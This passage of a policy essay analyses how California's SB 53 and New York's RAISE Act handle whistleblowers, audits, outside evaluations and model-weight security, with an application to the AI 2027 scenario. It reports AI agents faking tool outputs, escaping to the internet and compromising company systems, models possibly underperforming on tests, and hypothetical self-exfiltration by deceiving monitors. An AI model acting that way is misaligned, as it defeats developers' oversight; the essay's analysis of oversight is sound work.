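The change disappointed some early supporters. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called the narrower scope concerning, and Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said employees would need "a crystal ball" to know whether a danger was large enough. The newspaper compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways, which cover contractors and any safety hazard. Its evidence suggests that laws for other industries had for years protected reports about practices that may be legal, which Wiener had called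 "a very bold new step."

### What New York's labour law adds

An early version of the RAISE Act would have protected both employees and contractors, with a penalty of $10,000 per violation. In September 2025, the California committee described these protections as part of the bill that New York's legislature had passed, but its analysis cites an earlier text. The enacted law contains none of these protections.

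New York relies instead on section 740 of its Labor Law, which applies to every industry. It protects people who report a violation of the law or what they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger doesn't have to threaten 50 lives or $1 billion in property. The section also covers former employees and individual contractors, and its remedies include reinstatement and back pay.

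New York's general law is broader than SB 53's special one in several ways. In the example, it would protect both the researcher and the engineer if they worked in New York, and they could go to the DFS office or another public body. They would normally have to try to tell their employer first, except in cases such as an imminent and serious danger.

New York's section 740 doesn't require an anonymous channel or monthly updates, and it doesn't protect disclosures to the press. Most of the leading AI companies are based in California, so many of the people best placed to report a danger can't rely on it.

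### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In late September or early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's independent investigation.

On 8 October, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni told three of OpenAI's safety and advisory bodies, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that conduct considered normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for sudden dismissal. They said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they also denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, and feared that the company would use the dismissals to justify restricting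 METR's access.

Each researcher described a different explanation from OpenAI.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
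| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked |

OpenAI rejects this account. It said in a public statement that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Kelvin Chan, Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

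In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that all three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo said OpenAI strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, and METR declined to comment.

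Under Saunders's distinction, a person can mishandle confidential information without giving away intellectual property. Balesni's denial and part of what OpenAI alleges could therefore both be true, and the allegation doesn't mean that he revealed a trade secret.

Korbak and Balesni would probably count as covered employees, since they studied misalignment and ways to monitor models' reasoning. Wang also has a good claim to be covered, because although Forlini describes her as a program manager, the researchers' letter says she co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

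SB 53's protection also depends on whom the employee told. METR is not on the law's list of recipients, even when the developer itself has invited METR to investigate. If OpenAI did dismiss Korbak solely because of how he spoke to METR, that would not by itself violate SB 53's whistleblower provisions. The right-to-warn letter's third principle would have covered such contact, as long as he protected trade secrets, because METR is the kind of independent organisation the signatories had in mind.

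The researchers would have a stronger claim if they had also warned their managers about a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53, and could show that those warnings contributed to the dismissals. General disagreement about safety might not be enough. If they showed this contribution, OpenAI would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, and repeated breaches of its information policies could be a legitimate reason. It would need to show a court the details it has so far withheld from the public.

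Wang's case would depend on similar evidence. A company can dismiss a whistleblower for reading an executive's email without permission, but it can't use the email as a pretext for retaliation. A judge considering a temporary order would also have to weigh the effect on other employees, the main subject of the researchers' letter.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with bipartisan support in May 2025. According to Luskin, it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an AI security vulnerability or a violation in good faith. They would not have to show that anyone had broken the law or that the harm involved a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

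The bill also sets out full remedies and would stop companies from forcing these disputes into arbitration. It would apply in every state and close most of the gaps in SB 53 concerning contractors, former staff and smaller dangers.

The federal bill had not passed when Luskin wrote about it in October 2025, and there is no sign that Congress has passed it since. In California, Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would strengthen the state's protections, but for now SB 53 does not protect an outside tester who reports a dangerous but legal flaw in a California company's model.

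## Checking whether companies' disclosures are true

An employee can expose a false statement only if they notice it and are willing to risk their job. SB 53 and the RAISE Act forbid developers from lying about catastrophic risk, but neither requires an independent party to check what the companies publish, though earlier drafts of both did.

Companies also make honest mistakes that their own staff may not notice. Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure of three intrusions by Claude models relied on a search of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of tests in which the model also had internet access. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, staff found the missing transcripts, which showed a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic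 then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The company presumably made the July disclosure in good faith, and it found the error because it was preparing its records for an outsider.

### What an outside check can settle

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each new model's hacking skill before more than 500 employees use the model. It later reports that it ran the test, that the model completed 20% of the tasks, and that the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack is low. An outsider could check whether the company kept its promise, whether the 20% figure is correct, and whether the risk is low.

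An auditor can usually determine whether the company kept its promise by reading dated test logs and records of who had access to the model, which takes little expertise in AI. But the promise has to be precise. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have had to interpret the same ambiguous table as everyone else. A company that promises very little could also pass a compliance audit every year. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) pointed out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could in effect write that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant.

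The test result is harder to check. An evaluator with access to the model can catch an invented number by rerunning the test and seeing whether the score comes out near 20%. Showing that 20% is the best the model can do is much harder, because more attempts or better tools might raise the score, and a model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform.

An audit can't settle whether the risk is low as it can settle a date, because the answer depends on who might attack, how well the safeguards would work, and how likely it is that something unprecedented will happen. A reviewer can still find missing evidence and bad reasoning. In March, for example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed whether Anthropic's information was adequate and its analysis rigorous. Two competent reviewers can reach different conclusions, because this work is closer to refereeing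 a scientific paper than to auditing accounts.

### How the audit requirements disappeared

SB 1047 would have required developers to assess their models' risks and build safeguards, "subject to third-party auditing", before release, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In the part of his veto message that the committee quotes, he accepts the need for safety protocols and does not object to audits, but he criticizes the bill for not being based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading.

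The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have required an annual independent audit. That requirement was dropped before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and so before Hochul's later rewrite. New York's committees do not publish bill analyses like California's, so it is harder to trace why the requirement was dropped.

SB 53 did not require audits when it reached the committee in July 2025. The committee added a requirement, saying it was following the recommendation of the governor's working group for third-party assessments. Starting in 2030, each large developer would have had to be audited every year for compliance with its own safety plan. The delay was meant to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

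Kokotajlo's median forecast for expert-level AI is November 2028. If that is right, the first compulsory audit would have come more than a year after the technology it was meant to help control.

The amendments of 5 September removed the audits before they could take effect. A later analysis, also from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists this change first but gives no reason for it. Nobody explained it at the committee's hearing six days later either. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Senator Wiener goes through the main amendments without mentioning audits. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that the changes came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. Removing the audits moved the bill away from the working group's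 recommendations, though Billen said the changes brought it closer to them.

Industry pressure is the most obvious explanation. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the law was weakened after lobbying by technology companies. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed and was "not the limiting factor". Amodei does not specify in that statement whether the stronger version included audits.

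The final law also lacks some less noticed provisions that would have helped readers judge a voluntary check. Under the July text, a transparency report had to include:

- the results of any assessment by a third party under contract to the developer;
- how much access the third party had before release, and for how long;
- whether the third party was independent;
- any limits the developer placed on the assessment, or on what the third party could tell the public or officials.

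A developer now only has to report the extent to which it involved outside evaluators. It can write that a respected group tested the model without mentioning that the group had three days and needed the company's permission to publish. The final law also lacks the July text's ban on contracts that stop an outside assessor from warning the attorney general about a catastrophic risk.

### What the laws still provide

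A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties, but it does not have to use any. The two laws' other provisions bearing on accuracy depend on someone already suspecting a problem. The attorneys general can sue over a false statement or a failure to follow a framework, and can use their general powers to demand documents in an investigation. Employees can report problems to them, and developers must keep the unredacted text of each document for five years.

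ARI complained in November 2025 that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. It expected enforcement to rely on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General", and therefore to reach only fairly egregious cases. In support, it quoted the working group's report, in which the group warned that transparency alone is insufficient and said the tobacco industry had distorted public understanding despite the evidence. ARI was arguing against using SB 53 as the model for a federal law, but still called the act a good first step.

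The record so far fits ARI's prediction. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework because OpenAI had published both the framework and a system card that listed the safeguards it had left out. If the system card had been vaguer, outsiders would have had nothing to compare with the framework. Companies that disclose more are therefore easier to accuse, so a transparency law creates an unwelcome incentive to disclose little.

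New York's DFS office could presumably also use its rulemaking power to make developers file their outside evaluators' reports, or disclose the conditions attached to them. That would restore much of what California deleted. The power covers reporting and publication, so it is harder to read it as letting the office order an audit.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and empowering government bodies to verify their claims. It also concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". At present, OES has no power to test a model or inspect a company's records.

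### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

Since neither law requires an outside check, outsiders get access only when a company invites them. After the July intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who took no payment and spent six days in total on its premises. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and let them talk to staff.

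The investigation's terms were narrow. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that virtually all the data covered 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI had defined itself. The scope excluded the agents' use of message boards in training from May onwards and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded three questions a regulator would want answered: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were good enough. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims.

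They also could not run the internal model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from research use. They could describe what the agents did that week but not test what else the model might do.

Within those limits, the investigation produced legally relevant evidence. More than 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, contained deliberately faked outputs from the agents' tools. All the fakes the investigators saw were easy-to-notice tests of the technique, and they found that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". This finding helps OpenAI on whether the intrusion was reportable, since SB 53's deception category concerns a model that deceives its developer. It is also more convincing because it came from outsiders rather than OpenAI. But it covers one week and is not evidence of the agents' motives in May and June.

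Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Greenblatt was more positive and thought sharing the transcripts and raw reasoning set an excellent precedent. To its credit, OpenAI had planned for only two days but invited the investigators back twice when the data proved inadequate. The investigators reported that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. The main restriction was on what they could investigate, which readers can easily overlook when a report is titled "independent".

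### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models between February and July. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also found that a gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses, had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it revised an earlier judgement about chemical and biological risks as a result.

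Three METR staff, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called the review relatively lightweight because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic engaged them before it announced wider access for METR in October, and they did not have that access for this review.

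METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could truthfully say that METR agreed with its conclusion, but anyone who heard only that would miss METR's more important finding about the report's methods.

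Part of this judgement rests on examples in the internal report, which the public cannot see. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, and made no redactions, but readers still have to trust METR about the examples. That is better than trusting Anthropic, although METR needs Anthropic's cooperation for its future work.

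METR examined the company's records in more depth for two documents it published on 5 November. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The disagreement matters because both state laws leave each developer to decide whether its models have reached its own thresholds.

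The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much of an evaluator's evidence can be withheld from the public. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed the kinds it could not discuss. Even with better access, METR did not reach a definite answer, because much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together.

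The terms of such work differ a lot, even for the same evaluator. METR signed a standard confidentiality agreement for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publishing. Four companies voluntarily took part in the pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

| METR's work | What METR could see | The company's control over publication |
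|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation | Sensitive information, under a confidentiality agreement | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | METR reported no important redactions beyond those it noted |
| OpenAI investigation, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, almost all from one week | OpenAI limited the questions; METR noted important redactions |
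| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, and made no redactions |
| Research acceleration assessment, November 2026 | A private risk report and extensive other data | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and METR could say so |

SB 53 would let a company describe any of these as third-party involvement, without explaining the terms.

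### The arguments over compulsory audits

The best argument for a legal duty is that the companies that most need checking are the least likely to volunteer to be checked. xAI, which released a model in 2025 that failed the company's own honesty limit, was not among the four participants in METR's pilot. A company that cooperates can still choose the questions, as OpenAI did. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically, and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents or at least review the company's investigation.

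Opponents reply that auditors would have no agreed standard to apply, because nobody knows how to certify that a model is safe, and that a certificate might reassure people more than it should. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of state laws, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The opponents' objection is strong against a law that would have auditors pass or fail a company's conclusion about risk, but much weaker against the audits California dropped, which would have checked whether each company followed its own plan.

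The evidence on cost is more mixed. OpenAI provided the computing used to analyse the OpenAI transcripts, which METR estimated was worth about $400,000 at list prices. That is a lot for records of roughly one week, but only 0.08% of the revenue at which a company becomes a large developer. The shortage of qualified people is probably the bigger problem. The investigators had so little time that they relied heavily on OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts, and a version of GPT-5.6 had taken part in the intrusion. In one case, the model reading a transcript did not make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive.

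In the letter quoted in the September 2025 analysis, the trade groups called a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. Annual audits would reveal many such errors. Giving companies time to fix minor ones would address this objection while keeping the audits.

The objection about secrets is more serious. To check a claim about automated research, an auditor may need to know how a company trains its models and where its safeguards are weak. The auditor might leak this information or later join a competitor, and a few firms auditing the whole industry would know every company's methods. Confidentiality agreements and secure premises reduce the risk, but they also mean the public gets the auditor's conclusion and little of the evidence, as happened with METR in November.

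Auditors' independence is also hard to guarantee. METR did not charge OpenAI for its investigation, but a compulsory system covering every large developer could hardly depend on unpaid work. If companies chose and paid their auditors, a strict auditor might lose the client.

On balance, compulsory compliance audits seem justified, and waiting until 2030 for them seems excessive, since checking dates, access records and sign-offs does not require a mature science of AI safety. But they would provide only a small part of the outside testing and interviews that the AI 2027 authors want. METR's voluntary work at Anthropic is closer to this kind of scrutiny than anything in the dropped provisions.

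### What California's 2026 auditing laws do

Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) says SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". According to CIO Dive, the registry comes with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

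Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor, though both regulate the auditors that developers choose to hire.

The definition of a covered audit could still affect developers that volunteer for one. An early draft of California's AB 1405 covered only audits that another state law required, which would have left out SB 53 entirely. Both enacted laws define an audit more broadly, as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. A firm paid to check that a developer was following its SB 53 framework would probably have to register from 2029. A general risk review like METR's may fall outside the definition because it does not assess legal compliance. If it is covered, small research groups would have some extra paperwork to do before they could conduct such reviews.

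The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, saying they would create separate Californian rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. OpenAI gave up little by supporting the bills, since they did not oblige it to do anything, but its support makes it harder for the company to argue later that outside auditing is unworkable.

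The two laws also weaken the case for delaying required audits. In July 2025 the committee wanted to wait until 2030 so that there would be enough auditors. California now plans to have a registry of auditors in 2029, but it has no law requiring large AI developers to use an auditor.

Illinois may have gone further than California and New York by requiring third-party audits. ARI noted in 2025 that legislators in Illinois and Michigan had introduced bills that would require them, and Illinois enacted its own frontier AI law, SB 315, in 2026. AEI describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. That description leaves open whether Illinois requires audits, because it covers only what the three laws have in common, and California and New York do not require them.

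## Describing how model weights are protected

Both laws require a large developer to describe how it protects its unreleased model weights, but neither sets a minimum level of security. If someone steals the weights, the developer doesn't have to tell either state until the theft leads to a death or injury.

### Why stolen weights matter

Frontier models are expensive to train. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), mainly covered models whose training used more than $100 million in computing power. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost and needs only enough chips to run the model.

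The thief also escapes the company's safeguards. Monitoring and account bans work only on the company's own servers, and further training can stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google gives the removal of safeguards as the reason to secure the weights of models that could be badly misused. A safety case that relied on those safeguards would not cover the stolen copy.

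Fast progress makes a stolen model go out of date sooner. At the rate METR reported in November, the best models would, about seven months after the theft, be completing tasks four times as long as they could when it happened. But a stolen model that can do AI research could help the thief keep up. Google warns that anyone with such a model and enough computing power could reach far more powerful capabilities "in a short amount of time". Theft by a rival state, as happens in AI 2027, is therefore more worrying than theft by a criminal gang, which would get a very good hacking tool but probably couldn't run a large research programme with it.

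### What a developer has to describe

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the framework must cover the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer" by outsiders or the company's own people. The requirement covers tampering because someone who can alter the weights could give a model a hidden loyalty without stealing anything. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), its version of the RAISE rewrite, includes the same requirement but requires the description to be "in detail".

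The word "unreleased" is slightly ambiguous. Customers can use ChatGPT, but OpenAI has not released the weights of the models that run it. On the natural reading, a developer must describe how it protects such weights too. But a company could argue that the duty covers only models not yet on the market, which would leave out some of the most valuable targets for theft.

New York's June 2025 bill would have set a standard, although a loose one. A developer's safety plan had to describe "reasonable" protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors". The attorney general could also ask to see the plan with only the redactions required by federal law. The 2026 rewrite dropped both provisions.

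Both laws allow companies to redact their frameworks for cybersecurity reasons, among others. Redactions are therefore easier to justify in the description of how model weights are protected than anywhere else in the framework, and the public version of that description could lawfully be very short. Neither law requires the company to send officials a fuller version, though New York's office could ask for one by regulation.

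This is almost the reverse of what the AI 2027 authors requested, which was for the government to learn more than the public.

### RAND's five levels

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published a scale for rating the security of model weights. The scale defines each level by the strongest attackers that a company's defences would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
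|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a modest or opportunistic effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and malicious insiders |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Blockchain News quotes RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible", so no company could honestly claim to meet it today. RAND thinks reaching it will probably require help from the national security community.

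RAND also lists concrete measures for each level. But Google notes that RAND did not intend them as a complete standard, and Google uses only the goals behind them. Two companies could therefore both claim SL3 while having quite different defences.

A claimed security level can also become outdated even if the defences stay the same. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI determined in August that its Astra system might have reached a critical threshold for hacking ability. If criminals obtain models this capable, a small gang may be able to attack as effectively as a much larger organisation. Defences that were adequate for SL3 a year ago might then stop only attackers weaker than those SL3 is meant to stop.

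### Placing three companies on the scale

To place a company on RAND's scale, a reader needs to know which models the claim covers, the strongest attacker the company expects to stop, and whether anyone has tested the defences recently. None of the three companies below publishes all of this in its framework.

Google comes closest, because it matches its recommended levels to what a model can do:

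- for models that could seriously help with weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation, "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states;
- for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, SL3;
- for models that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams, SL4.

Google chose the lowest of these security levels for models that could aid cyberattacks, even though it thinks states might want to steal them. It reasons that automated defences would limit the damage, so stronger security would not be worth the harm to innovation.

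These are recommendations for the whole industry. Google says its own security may often exceed them, but it can also fall below them if Google judges it adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If every company used that exception, they could all end up with security no better than the weakest company's. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new 2+ level but criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement. The framework does not disclose which level Google's best model has now.

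OpenAI lists its defences in the Frontier Governance Framework, its legal document under SB 53. The company encrypts the weights, logs access to them and requires more than one person to approve access. It is also certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and hires outsiders to attack its systems. The framework doesn't give a RAND security level or identify the attackers these measures should stop, and the list could be true of a company at either SL2 or SL4.

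The list also includes running models in sandboxes, isolated environments with "restricted egress by default", so little can get out. OpenAI published this description on 28 May, two days after one of its agents had got onto the internet without permission. The description probably matched how OpenAI had designed its systems, but readers couldn't learn from it whether the design worked.

Anthropic says that its legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers how it protects weights. Its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reveals more about its goals. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the "ASL-3" protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The policy recommends RAND's SL4 only for the industry as a whole, for models that could automate AI research or replace rare experts in designing new biological weapons. Anthropic says it cannot commit to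 those recommendations unilaterally, so its own commitment is presumably below SL4.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports that ASL-3 specifies which attackers it covers and which it doesn't. This is the most useful information for placing a company on the scale, and it doesn't tell a thief how to break in.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's argument for making some commitments conditional, which is that a company that adopts them alone might fall behind less careful rivals. This is plausible for security, which slows researchers down. A thief who wants a powerful model can also target whichever company protects its model worst. But the same argument supports a legal minimum, since it would apply to every large developer.

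### A theft that has hurt nobody yet

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on 10 March 2027, a large developer's security team finds that an unknown outsider has copied all the weights of an unreleased model. The company's tests show that the model can break into well-defended corporate networks. As far as the company knows, nobody has used the stolen copy.

If someone steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the theft doesn't meet the condition in both laws that unauthorised access to weights "results in death or bodily injury". The theft also falls outside the categories for loss of control and deception, because a person took the weights and the model deceived nobody.

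The remaining category, harm from a catastrophic risk, applies only if the model itself does something on the laws' list, such as carrying out a cyberattack, but in this case a person stole the weights. Both laws count intangible property, and the weights could be worth more than $1 billion, but the company still has its own copy, so it probably hasn't lost the property.

The company therefore doesn't have to report the theft in either state. It doesn't have to include the theft in its quarterly summary either, because the summary covers risks from internal use.

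Under New York's June 2025 bill, the answer would probably have been different. AGORA's text of the bill lists "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of weights and does not mention injury. The theft would still have had to meet the bill's "demonstrable evidence" test, and the company could have argued that nobody knew what the thief intended. But the company's own tests had shown that the model was dangerous, and the thief could now use it without safeguards. I think that would have met the test, although the theft of a much weaker model might not have.

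Anthropic (2026) has since proposed a simpler rule in a policy framework written mainly for the federal government. The rule keeps most of SB 53's definition of an incident but counts stolen weights even if the theft injures no one. This is good evidence that large developers could accept such a rule, since Anthropic would have to follow it.

| Rule | Is the theft reportable on 10 March? | Deadline |
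|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | None |
| RAISE Act | No | None |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Probably | 9 a.m., 13 March |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Yes | 25 March |

If the model had copied its own weights to an outside server, the current laws might apply. The deception category requires a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a model that used deception to get past the company's monitoring and copy its weights would arguably have shown one. Oddly, theft by a hostile state is harder to bring within the laws than an escape by the model.

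Suppose that on 1 June someone uses the stolen model to attack a hospital, and a patient is injured. The injury makes the theft reportable, but the deadlines run from when the company discovers that the theft led to an injury or, in New York, has good reason to believe it did. Because the thief runs the model on other machines, the company has no logs of the attack and may never learn that its model was used. Even if it found out the same day, it would have until 4 June to report to New York and until 16 June to report to California, 86 and 98 days after it discovered the theft.

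Until then the company may stay silent about the theft, but telling customers in April that its weights were secure would probably break the ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk. A publicly traded company might also have to tell investors about the theft, although that rule exists to protect shareholders.

### What a company can safely publish

The AI 2040 plan would keep weights secret even from states while publishing nearly all AI research. Weights are easier to protect than algorithms because they are much larger. Under the plan's cap on data leaving a research centre, a thief would need days to copy the weights out, but a 100-kilobyte description of an algorithm would get out in a tenth of a second. The AI Futures Project thinks protecting algorithms at SL5 would be incredibly difficult, so it would rather limit the discovery of new ones than rely on keeping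 them secret.

Publishing the algorithms makes secret weights less valuable, since a rival with enough chips could train a similar model. AI 2040 would address this by having governments monitor the chips. California and New York can't do that, so the plan gives them little reason to require publication of algorithms. But the plan suggests that a state can ask for much more openness about AI research without asking for anything that would help someone copy the weights.

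Security is a harder case for disclosure because a detailed map of a company's network would help a thief. Engineers have long argued that a good system should stay secure even when attackers know its design, as long as the keys stay secret. That is sound advice for encryption, but a company's network also contains old software, mistakes and tired employees, which a thief could exploit.

Anthropic sensibly proposes that companies describe their security publicly in general terms and give a government agency detailed documents on request. Companies would also tell the agency what categories of weakness they had found through test attacks and how far they had got in fixing them. The table applies this approach to particular facts.

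| Information | Who could safely receive it |
|---|---|
| The RAND level claimed, and for which models | The public |
| The kinds of attacker the defences are not meant to stop | The public |
| Who last tested the defences, when, and how much the test covered | The public |
| Whether the testers reached the weights | The public, once the company has fixed the problem |
| Categories of weakness and progress on repairs | The state |
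| Network plans, unfixed flaws and the names of people with access | The company and its testers |

METR has already written a sample framework that commits a developer to at least RAND's SL3, without explaining how to break in.

The best objection to publishing a company's security level is that a low level would show attackers an easy target. A capable government can probably find this out for itself, but a criminal gang might not, and would have a reason to choose the company that admitted to SL2. But customers, investors and legislators would also see the admission and could press the company to improve. A state could reduce the danger by receiving the level first and giving the company a few months to strengthen its defences before publication.

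Companies might also redact more than they need to. Anthropic plans to have outside reviewers read the redacted passages in its risk reports and state publicly whether the redactions are reasonable, without revealing what the passages contain. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a similar check.

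## Applying both laws to the events of AI 2027

In the scenario's 2027, OpenBrain automates AI research and loses control of its best model. The only document about a new model that SB 53 and the RAISE Act would clearly require OpenBrain to publish that year is a transparency report for Agent-3-mini, a cheap version of a model it does not release. The public would learn about Agent-4, the model that turns against the company, from a newspaper, as in the scenario.

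Both laws would apply to OpenBrain. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the company is based in San Francisco, takes in $35 billion in 2026 and trains Agent-1 with 4 × 10^27 operations, 40 times the legal threshold.

AI 2027 gives only the month for most events, so the deadlines below assume that each 2027 event falls on the 15th. They also assume that OpenBrain obeys both laws and files its confidential summaries of internal risk on the last day of each quarter. Finally, they assume that every model runs partly in New York, because the RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating there. This last assumption is less likely to hold for Agent-2 and Agent-4, which OpenBrain never sells in 2027. If nobody in New York used them and no computer there ran them, the RAISE Act would not cover them.

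### The events and what each law requires

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two laws' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical, so the entries for the two states differ mainly in dates and recipients.

| Event | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Who learns through the laws, and by when | Does the public learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain uses Agent-1 for AI research, then releases it (early 2026) | Summary of internal risk; transparency report at release | Not yet in force | OES by 31 March 2026; everyone at release | Yes, at release |
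| OpenBrain uses Agent-2 for research and finds that it could survive outside the company (January 2027) | Summary of internal risk | Same | OES and the DFS office by 31 March | No |
| China steals Agent-2's weights (February) | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody | No |
| OpenBrain trains Agent-3 and uses it for research (March) | Summary of internal risk | Same | OES and the DFS office by 30 June | No |
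| OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini (July) | Transparency report | Same | Everyone by 15 July | Yes, about Agent-3-mini |
| Allied governments get access to Agent-3 (August) | Probably a transparency report, with heavy redactions | Same | Everyone by 15 August | Perhaps a little |
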